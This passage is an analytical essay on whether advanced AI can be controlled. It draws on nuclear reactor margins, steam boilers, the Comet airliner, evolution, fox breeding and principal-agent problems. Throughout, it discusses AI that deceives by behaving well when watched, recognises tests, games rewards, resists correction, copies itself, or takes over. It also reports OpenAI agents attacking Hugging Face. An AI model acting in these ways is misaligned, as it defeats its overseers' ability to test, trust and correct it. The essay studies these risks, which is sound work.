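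These numbers also count light use, but the point about committees is good. A machinist in 1900 couldn't bring in a motor and rebuild the factory around it, while a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. Electrification therefore seems a better guide to how long large productivity gains take than to how soon people start to rely on AI.

### From slow adoption to control

Even if AI takes decades to change the economy, it doesn't obviously follow that anyone can control it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor claim about diffusion, but argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than about the technology they are adopting. The blogger also doubts that AI belongs in the same category as electricity, because earlier technologies gave human minds better tools, while AI does some of the mind's work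 itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree that the slow electrification of factories, which Paul David described, is poor evidence that AI is controllable. In their guide they write that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The economic argument depends on slow diffusion, and the safety argument on the methods of control. In May 2026 they pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI.

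But the safety argument does depend on adoption in its response to the worry that an AI system will take a goal too literally and do terrible things to achieve it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system has to perform well at small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. If a robot sent to get paperclips as fast as possible steals them from the shop, its owner shuts it down and has it redesigned long before it runs anything important.

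This filter works only if behaviour in small tasks is a good guide to behaviour in large ones. A deceptive system might behave well while watched and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, "albeit an important one", and note that developers can look inside the model and use other AI systems to help catch it. How much this helps depends on the state of interpretability research.

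The filter also assumes that a system can't do serious harm until somebody adopts it. The AI Futures Project observes that AI companies are the quickest adopters. They face little regulation, know their own models well and start using new ones at once. Unlike an electric motor stored in a warehouse, an agent in a laboratory's test is already running and has tools. No factory or hospital had adopted the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

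Counting internal tests as deployment would preserve the claim that risks come mainly from deployment. But a company can start a test in an afternoon, so the slow spread of electricity and the internet would then be no reason to expect the risks to arrive slowly.

A better defence is that the attack was a failure of confinement, and that better confinement is the kind of ordinary control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The AI Futures Project agrees that such measures are valuable early on, but expects them to fail against much more capable systems. It compares the two situations to defending against an ordinary hacker and against a hostile intelligence agency. A good password will usually stop the hacker, but a government facing the agency also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment.

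This comparison assumes that future AI will be as able and as hostile as an intelligence agency, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption about ability. They think people using AI will stay roughly level with AI alone. The AI Futures Project answers that human records in every field keep being broken, so there is no reason to treat today's best performance as the limit of what is possible. The blogger adds that humans stopped being useful in human-computer chess teams around 2013. Speed doesn't explain every case in which AI outperforms humans. By the blogger's figures, humans had levelled off at about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins when the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

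Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability was never fixed, and that better AI often raises the performance of the people who use it. That is true, but it makes their claim hard to refute, since any advance in AI also counts as an advance in human ability. For control, it matters a lot whether people can trust the AI that helps them. If they can keep up with an AI system only by relying on a second one from the same company, they need some reason to think the second won't fail in the same way.

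### The authors' later positions

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of *AI 2027*'s authors. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. The *AI 2027* side thought this timeline more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that strong AGI would require long experience in the real world, which scaling up models in a laboratory couldn't replace.

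All five signatories of the statement agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. They said people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also said no current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres and technology companies.

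Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The two positions are compatible, because people can restrict a system they don't trust. But together they make safety depend heavily on companies choosing to limit what their systems may do, even when a less restricted system would earn more. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That seems right for errors that customers notice, but much less so for behaviour that tests don't detect.

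In their newsletter essay of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but not of the risks. Thompson argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that surprise even its makers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that openly available models are only months behind the best private ones, so restricting release gains a few months at most. They also pointed to automated tools that have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools were freely available to both attackers and defenders, and defenders made them part of their routine.

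They conceded that the change to AI-assisted hacking won't be smooth by default, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that the US government has so far done little to build resilience. But nearly all of this reply concerns people who misuse AI. It doesn't address a company's own agents doing something nobody asked for, which happened two months later.

### How the predictions have fared

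The prediction of slow economic change has held so far. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Thompson's May 2026 summary that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. But national averages can hide losses among particular groups of workers, and the early decades of electricity also looked uneventful.

Their claims about software have held up much less well. In 2025 they argued that more general models had not removed the need to write most of a product's code by hand. The blogger oliviahelens notes that a year later Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was writing about 90% of its own code. But they also predicted that human work would shift towards checking and controlling AI, which fits Anthropic's report that human review of code had become its bottleneck.

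One forecast in the joint statement failed within months. It said that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and wouldn't be able to operate on its own for long periods. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the company for not releasing the instructions, code or logs, and for describing a prompt thousands of lines long as a "single prompt". But they agreed that the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

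Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to have no decisive lead in persuasion or political forecasting. Their prediction about persuasion now looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't strictly refute the prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that donations were weak evidence of that, since people often give to charity voluntarily. But such a large lead over professionals is hard to reconcile with their reason for the prediction, which was that trained humans are already close to the limit of persuasion. Their forecasting prediction is difficult to score at all, because they didn't make clear how large a lead would count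 as decisive.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expected automation to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when AI begins to improve itself. Nothing has clearly contradicted this, but Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads has risen steeply, which suggests that a gradual change can still be fast. They don't believe that self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the AI systems. But they acknowledge, in a passage that the joint statement quotes, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does begin to improve itself.

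## The comparison with nuclear energy and learning from accidents

AI that improves itself would be a process driven by its own output, like a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists have controlled nuclear chain reactions since 2 December 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago. It worked on the first attempt.

In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing two or three more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, is steady, or "critical", if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1.

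### How Fermi's team knew where to stop

The reactor was a pile of graphite bricks, many of them with uranium inside. Each new layer raised k, because a bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface. The team had to work out in advance which layer would make the pile critical, so that they would not reach that point by accident.

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account for the US government, describes how the pile's builders predicted the layer at which it would become critical. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. This activity, A, climbs towards infinity as the pile approaches the critical point, which makes it hard to extrapolate. So they plotted R²/A instead, where R is the effective radius of the pile. That number falls to zero at the critical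 point, and they extended the line on the graph to find the layer at which it would reach zero.

They needed the graph because their earlier estimates were off. The pile became critical at three quarters of the height called for by the most cautious estimates, which were generous to make sure the pile would work at all. Smyth concludes that earlier experiments had given values of k that were too low. Underestimating k was unsafe because builders who relied on the estimates alone could have gone well past the critical layer.

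During construction, strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, prevented a chain reaction, and any one of them was enough. The US Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* describes the other precautions on the day. An automatic rod would drop in if the reaction passed a set level. A physicist stood by with an axe to cut the rope that held up another rod, and a squad waited to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. Late in the morning the automatic rod dropped in because someone had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. That afternoon the pile reached a k of 1.0006 and ran for 28 minutes at about half a watt.

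Chicago Pile-1, the first artificial nuclear reactor, had no radiation shielding and no cooling. Fermi had persuaded his superior that the calculations ruled out an explosion, but the official historians still called it a gamble to run a "possibly catastrophic experiment" in the middle of a big city.

### A margin of 0.65 percent

The equation for a growing chain reaction is short. If each neutron lasts l seconds on average, then after t seconds the number of neutrons is

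N(t) = N(0) × e^((k − 1)t / l)

If k = 1.001 and neutrons have a lifetime of 0.0001 seconds, which is typical for those that come straight out of a splitting nucleus, power grows in one second by a factor of e^(0.001 × 1 / 0.0001) = e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Nio (2025) points out in *Overview of Nuclear Reactor Physics and Kinetics* that a reactor running at 1 megawatt would reach 22,000 megawatts in that second if nothing slowed the increase. No operator could control such a rise, and MIT's *Reactor Operation Without Feedback Effects* describes neutrons with lifetimes this short as beyond the control of machines as well.

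Reactors are controllable because about 0.65% of the neutrons arrive late. They come from fragments of split nuclei, which take around 12 seconds on average to release them. With these delayed neutrons included, the average lifetime becomes

0.9935 × 0.0001 + 0.0065 × 12.2 ≈ 0.079 seconds

At the same k, the power now takes 0.079 / 0.001 = 79 seconds to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), instead of a tenth of a second. In one second it rises by about 1.3%. Other approximations give slightly different growth times (69 seconds in Nio, 83 in BYU's *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*), but all of them leave time to push a rod back in.

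This works only while the reaction needs the late neutrons to keep going. Once k is more than about 0.65% above 1, the fast neutrons sustain the growth by themselves. Fermi's k of 1.0006 was less than a tenth of the way from 1 to that threshold. A reactor training text from nuceng.ca (2004) attributes the 1986 explosion of the Chernobyl core to growth sustained by the fast neutrons alone.

Chernobyl also shows that someone has to pass the knowledge on. When the operators pressed the emergency button, the graphite sections at the ends of the control rods briefly increased the reaction at the bottom of the core. Soviet engineers had noticed the effect at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't know about it.

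Fermi learned from his theory that a margin existed and how wide it was, but the theory didn't create the margin. If uranium released all its neutrons at once, his equations would have been just as good, but his reactor would have been nearly impossible to run.

### One calculation that held and one that didn't

When scientists were designing the atomic bomb, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the reaction would then spread through the whole atmosphere. The scientists couldn't approach this problem step by step, because a failed experiment would have left nobody to learn from it.

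They settled the question with a calculation before the first bomb test in July 1945. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the physicist Hans Bethe, who recalled that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, and that Konopinski showed such a fire to be "incredibly impossible". Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in 1946.

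The three physicists compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would produce with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. Where they didn't know a number, they assumed a dangerous value. According to the abstract, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses "always overcompensate the gains". The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could produce such temperatures. They still ended by asking for further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental evidence behind it.

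Eight years later, designers from the same laboratory got a different calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives a predicted yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. Other accounts give best estimates from 5 to 7. The bomb produced 15 megatons, almost double the predicted maximum. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

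The designers misjudged the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* notes that only 40% was lithium-6, the form they were counting on. They treated the rest, lithium-7, as practically inert, but the explosion's very fast neutrons break it up too, producing more fuel for fusion.

The range of 4 to 8 megatons gave no protection because it allowed for errors only in the reactions the designers had included, and they had left one out. An error of that size would also have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. It still wouldn't have set fire to the air, because that factor applied only at temperatures no bomb could reach and already rested on pessimistic assumptions. But I doubt many people would want to rely on that kind of argument again.

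### What a margin for AI would need

To control AI development the way Fermi controlled his nuclear reactor, developers would need to measure some quantity as they go and know the value at which they would lose control. They would also need enough time to act between noticing trouble and being unable to stop it.

AI developers have many measurements, such as perplexity and Epoch's index of capabilities, but nobody knows at what value of either a model becomes uncontrollable. Companies also set thresholds, such as the "High" rating for self-improvement that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra. These are judgements about what a model can do, and no theory connects them to the point where control is lost. In reactor physics, by contrast, a k of 1.0065 marks the point where a reactor runs away.

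Time is a more promising source of margin. People still review much of the code that AI writes and choose what to try next, which slows AI development loosely as delayed neutrons slow a reactor's chain reaction. If those steps take weeks, a cycle of improvement takes weeks, however fast the models write code. But AI companies have a strong commercial incentive to remove the delay that people cause, whereas nobody can remove the delayed neutrons from uranium. A company could keep the delay by requiring human approval for each stage of building a successor, but the margin would then depend on that company's policy, and a competitor's policy may differ.

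AI models are also harder to control than early reactors because they are easier to copy. Fermi's pile contained over six tons of uranium metal, 34 tons of uranium oxide and almost 400 tons of graphite, according to the Department of Energy, and nobody could have duplicated it quickly. A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who obtains it and has enough computers can run the model without the original developer's precautions.

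The measurements are also less trustworthy. If a model recognises a test and behaves better during it, a graph like Fermi's will make the danger look further off than it is.

AI developers have weaker theory to work from than the designers of Castle Bravo, who had good equations with one term missing. They may still be able to make AI safe, since most engineers in history started without good equations and made their machines safe by studying the ones that failed.

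### Boilers and airliners

Steam boilers killed people for decades before anyone could explain why they burst. In 1848 the US Commissioner of Patents published a count of 233 explosions on American steamboats since 1816, with about 2,500 deaths. Some engineers believed that overheated boilers turned water into hydrogen, which then blew up. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to test this by building small boilers and deliberately abusing them. The experiments disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a slow build-up of ordinary steam pressure could burst a boiler violently.

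Congress required proper inspections of steamboats in 1852, but boilers on land went largely unregulated for much longer. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state introduced boiler rules two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915, about eighty years after the experiments in Philadelphia.

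Aviation also had a false start, but it learned faster. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. One broke up near Elba in January 1954. The airline stopped flying Comets, made some modifications, and resumed in March without knowing the cause. In April another broke up near Naples. Investigators then put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including the real ones the plane had already made, the cabin split from a crack that started at the corner of a window.

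De Havilland had run a similar test before, and its test section had survived at least 16,000 cycles. But engineers had earlier pumped that section up to twice the normal pressure, which happened to strengthen the metal at the corners and made the section tougher than those in the aircraft the company sold.

| | Earlier record | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Boilers, United States | About 80 deaths a year on steamboats alone, 1816 to 1848 | About 13 deaths a year from boilers and other pressure vessels, 1992 to 2001 |
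| Airliners, worldwide | One death per 350,000 passenger boardings, 1968 to 1977 | One death per 13.7 million boardings, 2018 to 2022 |

The boiler figures come from different kinds of counts, so they are only a rough guide. They understate the improvement because the country had far more boilers by the 1990s. The airline figures, from Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT, amount to a 39-fold fall in risk.

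Learning from an accident requires that enough people survive it and still have enough control to change the machine. Someone also has to notice the failure. A boiler explosion is obvious, but asbestos killed for decades before most people connected it to the deaths. Finally, the failure has to resemble later ones. A crack at a window corner in one Comet airliner was good evidence about every other Comet, and about any pressurised cabin with sharp corners.

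AI meets the first condition for now. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did damage, but people stopped it and could study what had happened. The best-known argument for pessimism about control concerns whether AI failures will keep meeting these conditions.

### The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made that argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are writing about superhuman AI, which doesn't exist yet, not about chatbots.

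They don't think alignment is impossible. As Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains, they believe people could solve it by trial and error, the way the pioneers of flight did, with some of them dying along the way. The trouble is that trial and error needs another trial. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Before an AI system is able to overpower humanity, developers can correct their mistakes.
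2. Once a system is able to do so, a serious mistake in its goals could be the last one, because it would resist correction and succeed.
3. Methods that worked on the weaker systems may fail on the stronger one, since it has abilities and options that they lacked.
4. So the methods have to work the first time anyone uses them on a system that powerful.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* names untestability and irreversibility as the two main difficulties. Developers can experiment on systems just below the dangerous level, but they can't be sure of staying below it, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the lessons from those experiments to be of limited use above it.

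*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page on the book's website, draws a pessimistic lesson from Fermi's reactor. It stresses how thin the margin was between a useful reactor and an exploding one, and that Fermi's team had worked out the rules before they needed them. AI developers have no such rules. The physicists at Los Alamos also had only one try at the atmosphere problem. They got through it because they could calculate a limit, which nobody knows how to do for a superhuman mind.

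Critics mostly dispute the third step. They argue that AI has improved gradually, and that a model slightly too weak to take over will have a lot in common with one that is slightly stronger. If the stronger model is going to lie or ignore instructions, its predecessors will probably do some of that first, clumsily, and developers will have years of practice dealing with it before a model is strong enough to take over. Critics also argue that the first dangerous system will face people equipped with other AI systems almost as good.

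The record so far gives this reply some support. Even reasoning models did not produce a huge leap on Epoch's index, and the Hugging Face attack was the sort of clumsy early failure that critics expect.

The reply is that smooth progress can still cross a sharp threshold. A nuclear pile with a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 1.006 is almost identical to one with a k of 1.007, and adding a few bricks turns the first into the second, but an operator can control only the first. This example shows that such thresholds can exist, but not that AI has one.

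Deception gives a better reason to expect a sharp line between weaker and stronger models. A model with goals its developers wouldn't like does best by behaving well while it is too weak to win a conflict, but a slightly more capable successor with the same goals might do better by resisting. The two could be nearly the same inside and still act differently, so the first model's good behaviour would be poor evidence about the second. This reasoning doesn't apply to models that are careless or follow instructions too literally, because they have no reason to hide those faults. I find the gradualist reply fairly convincing for those failures and much less so for deception.

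Learning from accidents also takes time, which AI developers may not give themselves. After the second crash, the Comet didn't carry passengers across the Atlantic until a redesigned version entered service in 1958. OpenAI tends to release a new model every couple of months. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, also complained about the pace of AI development to the New York City Council that October. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* quotes him on moving fast and fixing things later: "That works for a photo sharing app." He expects something like the Hugging Face attack to happen again with much more capable AI, and wants development to slow down so that research on control can catch up.

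The single-try argument fails if people could undo a takeover, or if failures in weak systems are a reliable guide to failures in strong ones. I don't see much hope of undoing a takeover by something that is better than people at everything. Whether weak systems are a reliable guide is an open question, and developers can gather evidence about it now. Before training each new model, they could write down how they expect it to misbehave and which of their existing fixes will still work, and then check. A long run of correct predictions would be the nearest thing they have to Fermi's line on the graph. It would still be weakest as evidence about deception, because a deceptive model would have reason to behave as predicted until it no longer needed to.

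## The comparison with evolution, animals and organisations

Some people think the right precedents for frontier AI are things that act for themselves, such as evolved minds, animals, companies and states. One reason is that a deceptive model, unlike a boiler, could behave well during an inspection and badly afterwards.

### What evolution selected for and what it produced

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Biologists call the quantity it tends to increase inclusive genetic fitness. It counts an organism's success in passing on its genes both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who carry the same genes. By the rule that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, a gene for helping a relative spreads if

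r × b > c

where r is how closely the two are related (one half for full siblings), b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and c is the number the helper gives up. Giving up one child so that a sister can have three more passes the test, because 1.5 is greater than 1.

As a training target, this is about as exact as anyone could ask for. The argument from evolution goes on from there:

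1. Selection judged our ancestors by this one measure for millions of years.
2. It produced people who want food, sex, status and the company of their children, all of which used to lead to more descendants.
3. Hardly anyone wants genetic fitness itself. When people invented contraception, they used it.
4. So a process can select hard for one goal and produce a capable mind with other goals, and the difference may not show until that mind has new options.

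Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this to AI in a passage that *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* quotes. He argues that training on an exact target doesn't put that target inside the system, and that it failed to do so "in the only case we know about". *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on the website of his book with Soares, compares natural selection with AI training because both blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour is right. A model that developers reward for helpful answers might therefore end up pursuing something that merely accompanied the reward, such as approval.

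### Pope's reply

*Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* attacks this argument. Its author, Quintin Pope, wrote a sequel while he was a doctoral student in computer science, and it won a $50,000 prize. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024) reports that he puts the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%.

His main objection is that evolution never acted on anyone's values directly. Selection changes genes, which build a brain with certain learning rules and a reward system that makes sugar pleasant and burns painful. The brain then forms its values over a lifetime of experience. Training a model has no such extra layer, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, directly changes what produces the behaviour.

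Evolution also had almost no chance of making people want genetic fitness. No ancestral human had the concept, so none could have valued it, and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. Language models have such concepts. The essay *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* points out that Claude Opus 4.5 can define inclusive genetic fitness and list what people would want from a better dog.

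A system can understand an aim without having it. Yudkowsky and Soares's page argues that a system can imitate friendliness without being friendly, just as a person can predict what a drunk will say without getting drunk. The breeding essay accepts this, but argues that training can tie a concept to behaviour. Its example is a model that recognises a distressed user's irrational belief and gently questions it. The usual failure is that the model flatters the belief instead, which the essay attributes to the developers, because they also train models to be enjoyable to talk to.

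Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that every brain learns afresh. Ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs on different data, so differences in their behaviour, such as the use of contraception, are unsurprising. People usually treat contraception instead as the behaviour of one system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one.

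Pope prefers to study how individual people acquire their values, since this has happened billions of times and researchers can observe it. Someone who grows up loving dogs rarely comes to want a world without them, and more power probably wouldn't change that. He doesn't claim that people value reward itself, since most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a member of their family. This is mixed news for developers, because values they didn't mean to teach can also survive temptation.

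### Why humans leapt ahead

Some writers also use evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", in which AI suddenly becomes capable in many areas at once and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Human brains changed little while people went from stone tools to spacecraft, and these writers think AI may make a similar jump.

Pope attributes the human jump to culture. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns dies with it, and only a slight change in the species' genes carries over. Once people could teach each other, part of that learning survived. He assumes two updates to a brain per second and a generation of 20 years:

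2 per second × 31.5 million seconds a year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Evolution takes one step in that time. If one part in 10,000 of what people learned reached the next generation, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as biology. These figures are guesses, and they treat one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even if they were far off.

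AI developers have no such reserve, because they already spend most of their computing on training one large model. Pope mentions an experimental method that put 10 to 40 times as much computing into an inner learning process as into the outer one. Other researchers then removed almost all of the inner process and got about the same performance. He still thinks AI could improve very fast by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data. He considers the second riskier, because the feedback could move a model away from human values.

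### Answers to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) objects that AI research by AI is much like people working out how to teach other people, which is the mechanism Pope credits with the human leap in capabilities. Many fast copies of a model that could do a researcher's job might speed up progress enormously, even without a billion-fold gap between inner and outer learning.

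Mowshowitz also asks what we would think if humans had turned out to strive consciously for genetic fitness. That would have reassured people about AI, so the opposite result should worry them a little. One can write the disagreement as a ratio:

P(humans ignore fitness, if training usually misses its target) / P(humans ignore fitness, if training usually hits its target)

The further this number is above 1, the more the human case should worry us. On Pope's view, it is close to 1, because evolution would have failed either way. In the comments on the *Response*, he says that a world of fitness-seeking humans would contradict nearly all his models of how learning works. Mowshowitz grants there that if the outcome was that inevitable, people should discuss the mechanisms behind it instead of citing the outcome.

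Pope seems right that we can learn very little from evolution about how often training will fail to produce the intended goal. But even a single case shows that selecting for a goal doesn't guarantee a mind that has it, and full control requires that guarantee. His point about separate training runs also gives some support to the other side, because if values depend on the details of each run, developers who keep changing their data and methods can't be sure what values the next run will produce, as Mowshowitz notes.

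Reasoning models may revive part of the analogy. A reader of Pope's essay asked whether a very long chain of thought is a substantial inner process between weight updates, much like an animal's learning between steps of evolution. Another reader answered that developers can train on what the chain contains, while evolution can't act on what an animal learned, and that the model starts each chain with human values already represented in its weights. The first advantage requires a chain that people can read, and the same reader expected developers to give that up eventually because human language isn't the best medium for every problem.

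A different answer is that evolution produced what it selected for. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that intelligence hugely increased human fitness, and that if clever species tended to stop reproducing, we would expect to find the ruins they left. In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, one side scores human fitness at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. The other replies that people could spread their genes far more than they do, know it, and choose not to. Both are true, but it's too early to call the matter settled, because humans are the only species to have got this far and more than half the world's countries now have birth rates too low to keep their populations steady.

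### Breeding without understanding

AI systems may be subject to natural selection themselves. *The Selfish Machine* reports an argument by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that these systems already meet the three conditions for selection. Models vary, later ones inherit from earlier ones (as GPT-3 did from GPT-2), and the market eliminates unsuccessful ones. The worry is that selection would favour a drive to dominate.

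Cattle meet the same conditions, but they are fairly docile because farmers have done much of the selecting for thousands of years. It therefore matters a great deal who does the selecting. Customers select for obedience when they drop disobedient models, but a model that could copy itself without permission would face something more like selection in the wild.

Breeders can change an animal's behaviour a great deal without understanding how the animal works. In 1959 Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia in which he and Lyudmila Trut bred only the silver foxes that were tamest with people. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human contact and whimpered for attention like dogs. Nobody knew which genes were responsible. Some foxes also had floppy ears or white patches, which the experimenters hadn't selected for, though some of these traits may already have been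 present in the founding animals, which came from fur farms.

Dogs are the most encouraging case. The breeding essay lists changes since they split from wolves, including lower levels of stress hormones and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and notes that many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. This is practical control, but it falls well short of full control. Even after more than ten thousand years of breeding, a common estimate for the United States is 4.5 million dog bites a year.

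Gradient descent has some advantages over breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while training adjusts every weight toward the desired behaviour. But the essay also concedes that training sometimes changes a model's character in strange ways rarely seen in people, and that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might replace us with better owners.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that breeders were much cleverer than their animals and had many generations to correct mistakes. No fox knew that its behaviour towards the experimenter determined whether it would breed. But if a model can recognise a test, selecting for good behaviour in tests may partly select for recognising them.

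### Toads in Queensland

In 1935 scientists working for Queensland's sugar industry imported about 100 cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles damaging the crop. They bred the toads and released a few thousand young. The toads did little to control the beetles, many of which stayed out of reach on the cane, but they ate many other things, and their poison killed native predators. Australia now has perhaps 200 million of them. The fastest toads reach new territory first and breed with each other there, so the invasion has sped up from about 10 kilometres a year in its early decades to about 50.

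Testing before release can prevent this. In the 1920s Australian scientists wanted to use a South American moth to destroy the prickly pear, a cactus that had overrun huge areas of farmland. They first checked that its caterpillars wouldn't eat crops. Within about ten years the moth had cleared most of the cactus. People later took it to the Caribbean, and by 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacks native cacti. The tests were sound, but they covered only the plants that mattered in Australia.

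Some releases can be reversed. By 1989, an eight-year trapping campaign had rid Britain of coypus, large rodents that had escaped from fur farms. It helped that they lived mainly in one region.

The AI equivalent of releasing animals into the wild is losing control of a model's copies, since a company can't recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. But the copies don't breed, and they need expensive hardware. They spread only as far as people run them, or as far as AI agents gain access to enough computers to run the copies themselves.

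### The gorilla problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a harsher animal precedent in *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors we share with gorillas accidentally gave rise to humans, who are far more intelligent than gorillas, and gorillas now survive only if we let them. His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. The gorillas of the Virunga mountains had fallen to about 250 by 1981, but recovered to about 600 by 2016 because people decided to protect them.

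It isn't obvious that intelligence made humans a threat to gorillas. People have had brains as large as ours for 100,000 years or more, and for nearly all of that time they posed little threat to gorillas. The threat came with guns, farms and a population of billions, all products of the culture that Pope describes. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills starved in the Australian interior beside a creek where Aboriginal people had lived for generations. The smarter animal doesn't always win, either. Cane toads have wiped out local populations of quolls, marsupials that are much smarter than the toads.

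If culture and numbers matter more than raw intelligence, keeping tools and access away from a clever machine should help, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose. But frontier AI already has many of the advantages that took humans so long to acquire, because it gets much of human culture from its training text and a company can run thousands of copies.

The main difference is that gorillas didn't design humans. They couldn't choose what our ancestors learned, test them or stop their development. Developers can do all of this with AI, so Russell's example shows what losing control would mean better than it shows how likely that is.

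### Companies and states

People already live with organisations that are more capable than any individual. Airbus can design and build an airliner, which no one person could do. People keep such organisations under partial control through law, audits, elections and competition, though sometimes only after a long delay. England chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade in spices. By 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army, and the government didn't take over its rule of India until 1858.

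Economists study one source of the trouble as the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder, relies on an agent, such as a manager. ("Agent" here means anyone who acts for somebody else.) The agent wants something different and also knows more, either about its own abilities and intentions or about what it has actually done. In the simplest model, an agent who cares only about the payoff stays honest if

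p × L > g

where g is the gain from cheating, L is the loss if the principal finds out, and p is the chance of that. If a clerk could steal $1,000 and would lose $20,000 when caught, auditors need to catch slightly more than one theft in 20.

The problem gets worse when the principal rewards something measurable instead of what it wants. The American bank Wells Fargo pressed its staff to sell more accounts per customer, and employees responded by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for, perhaps 3.5 million by the bank's later count. When an AI model does the same thing, scoring well without doing the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking.

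Volkswagen's diesel cars are a precedent for AI models that recognise tests. The cars contained software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. Laboratory tests missed this for years, until researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board and found up to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. AI developers can similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in normal use, provided the model can't distinguish the two.

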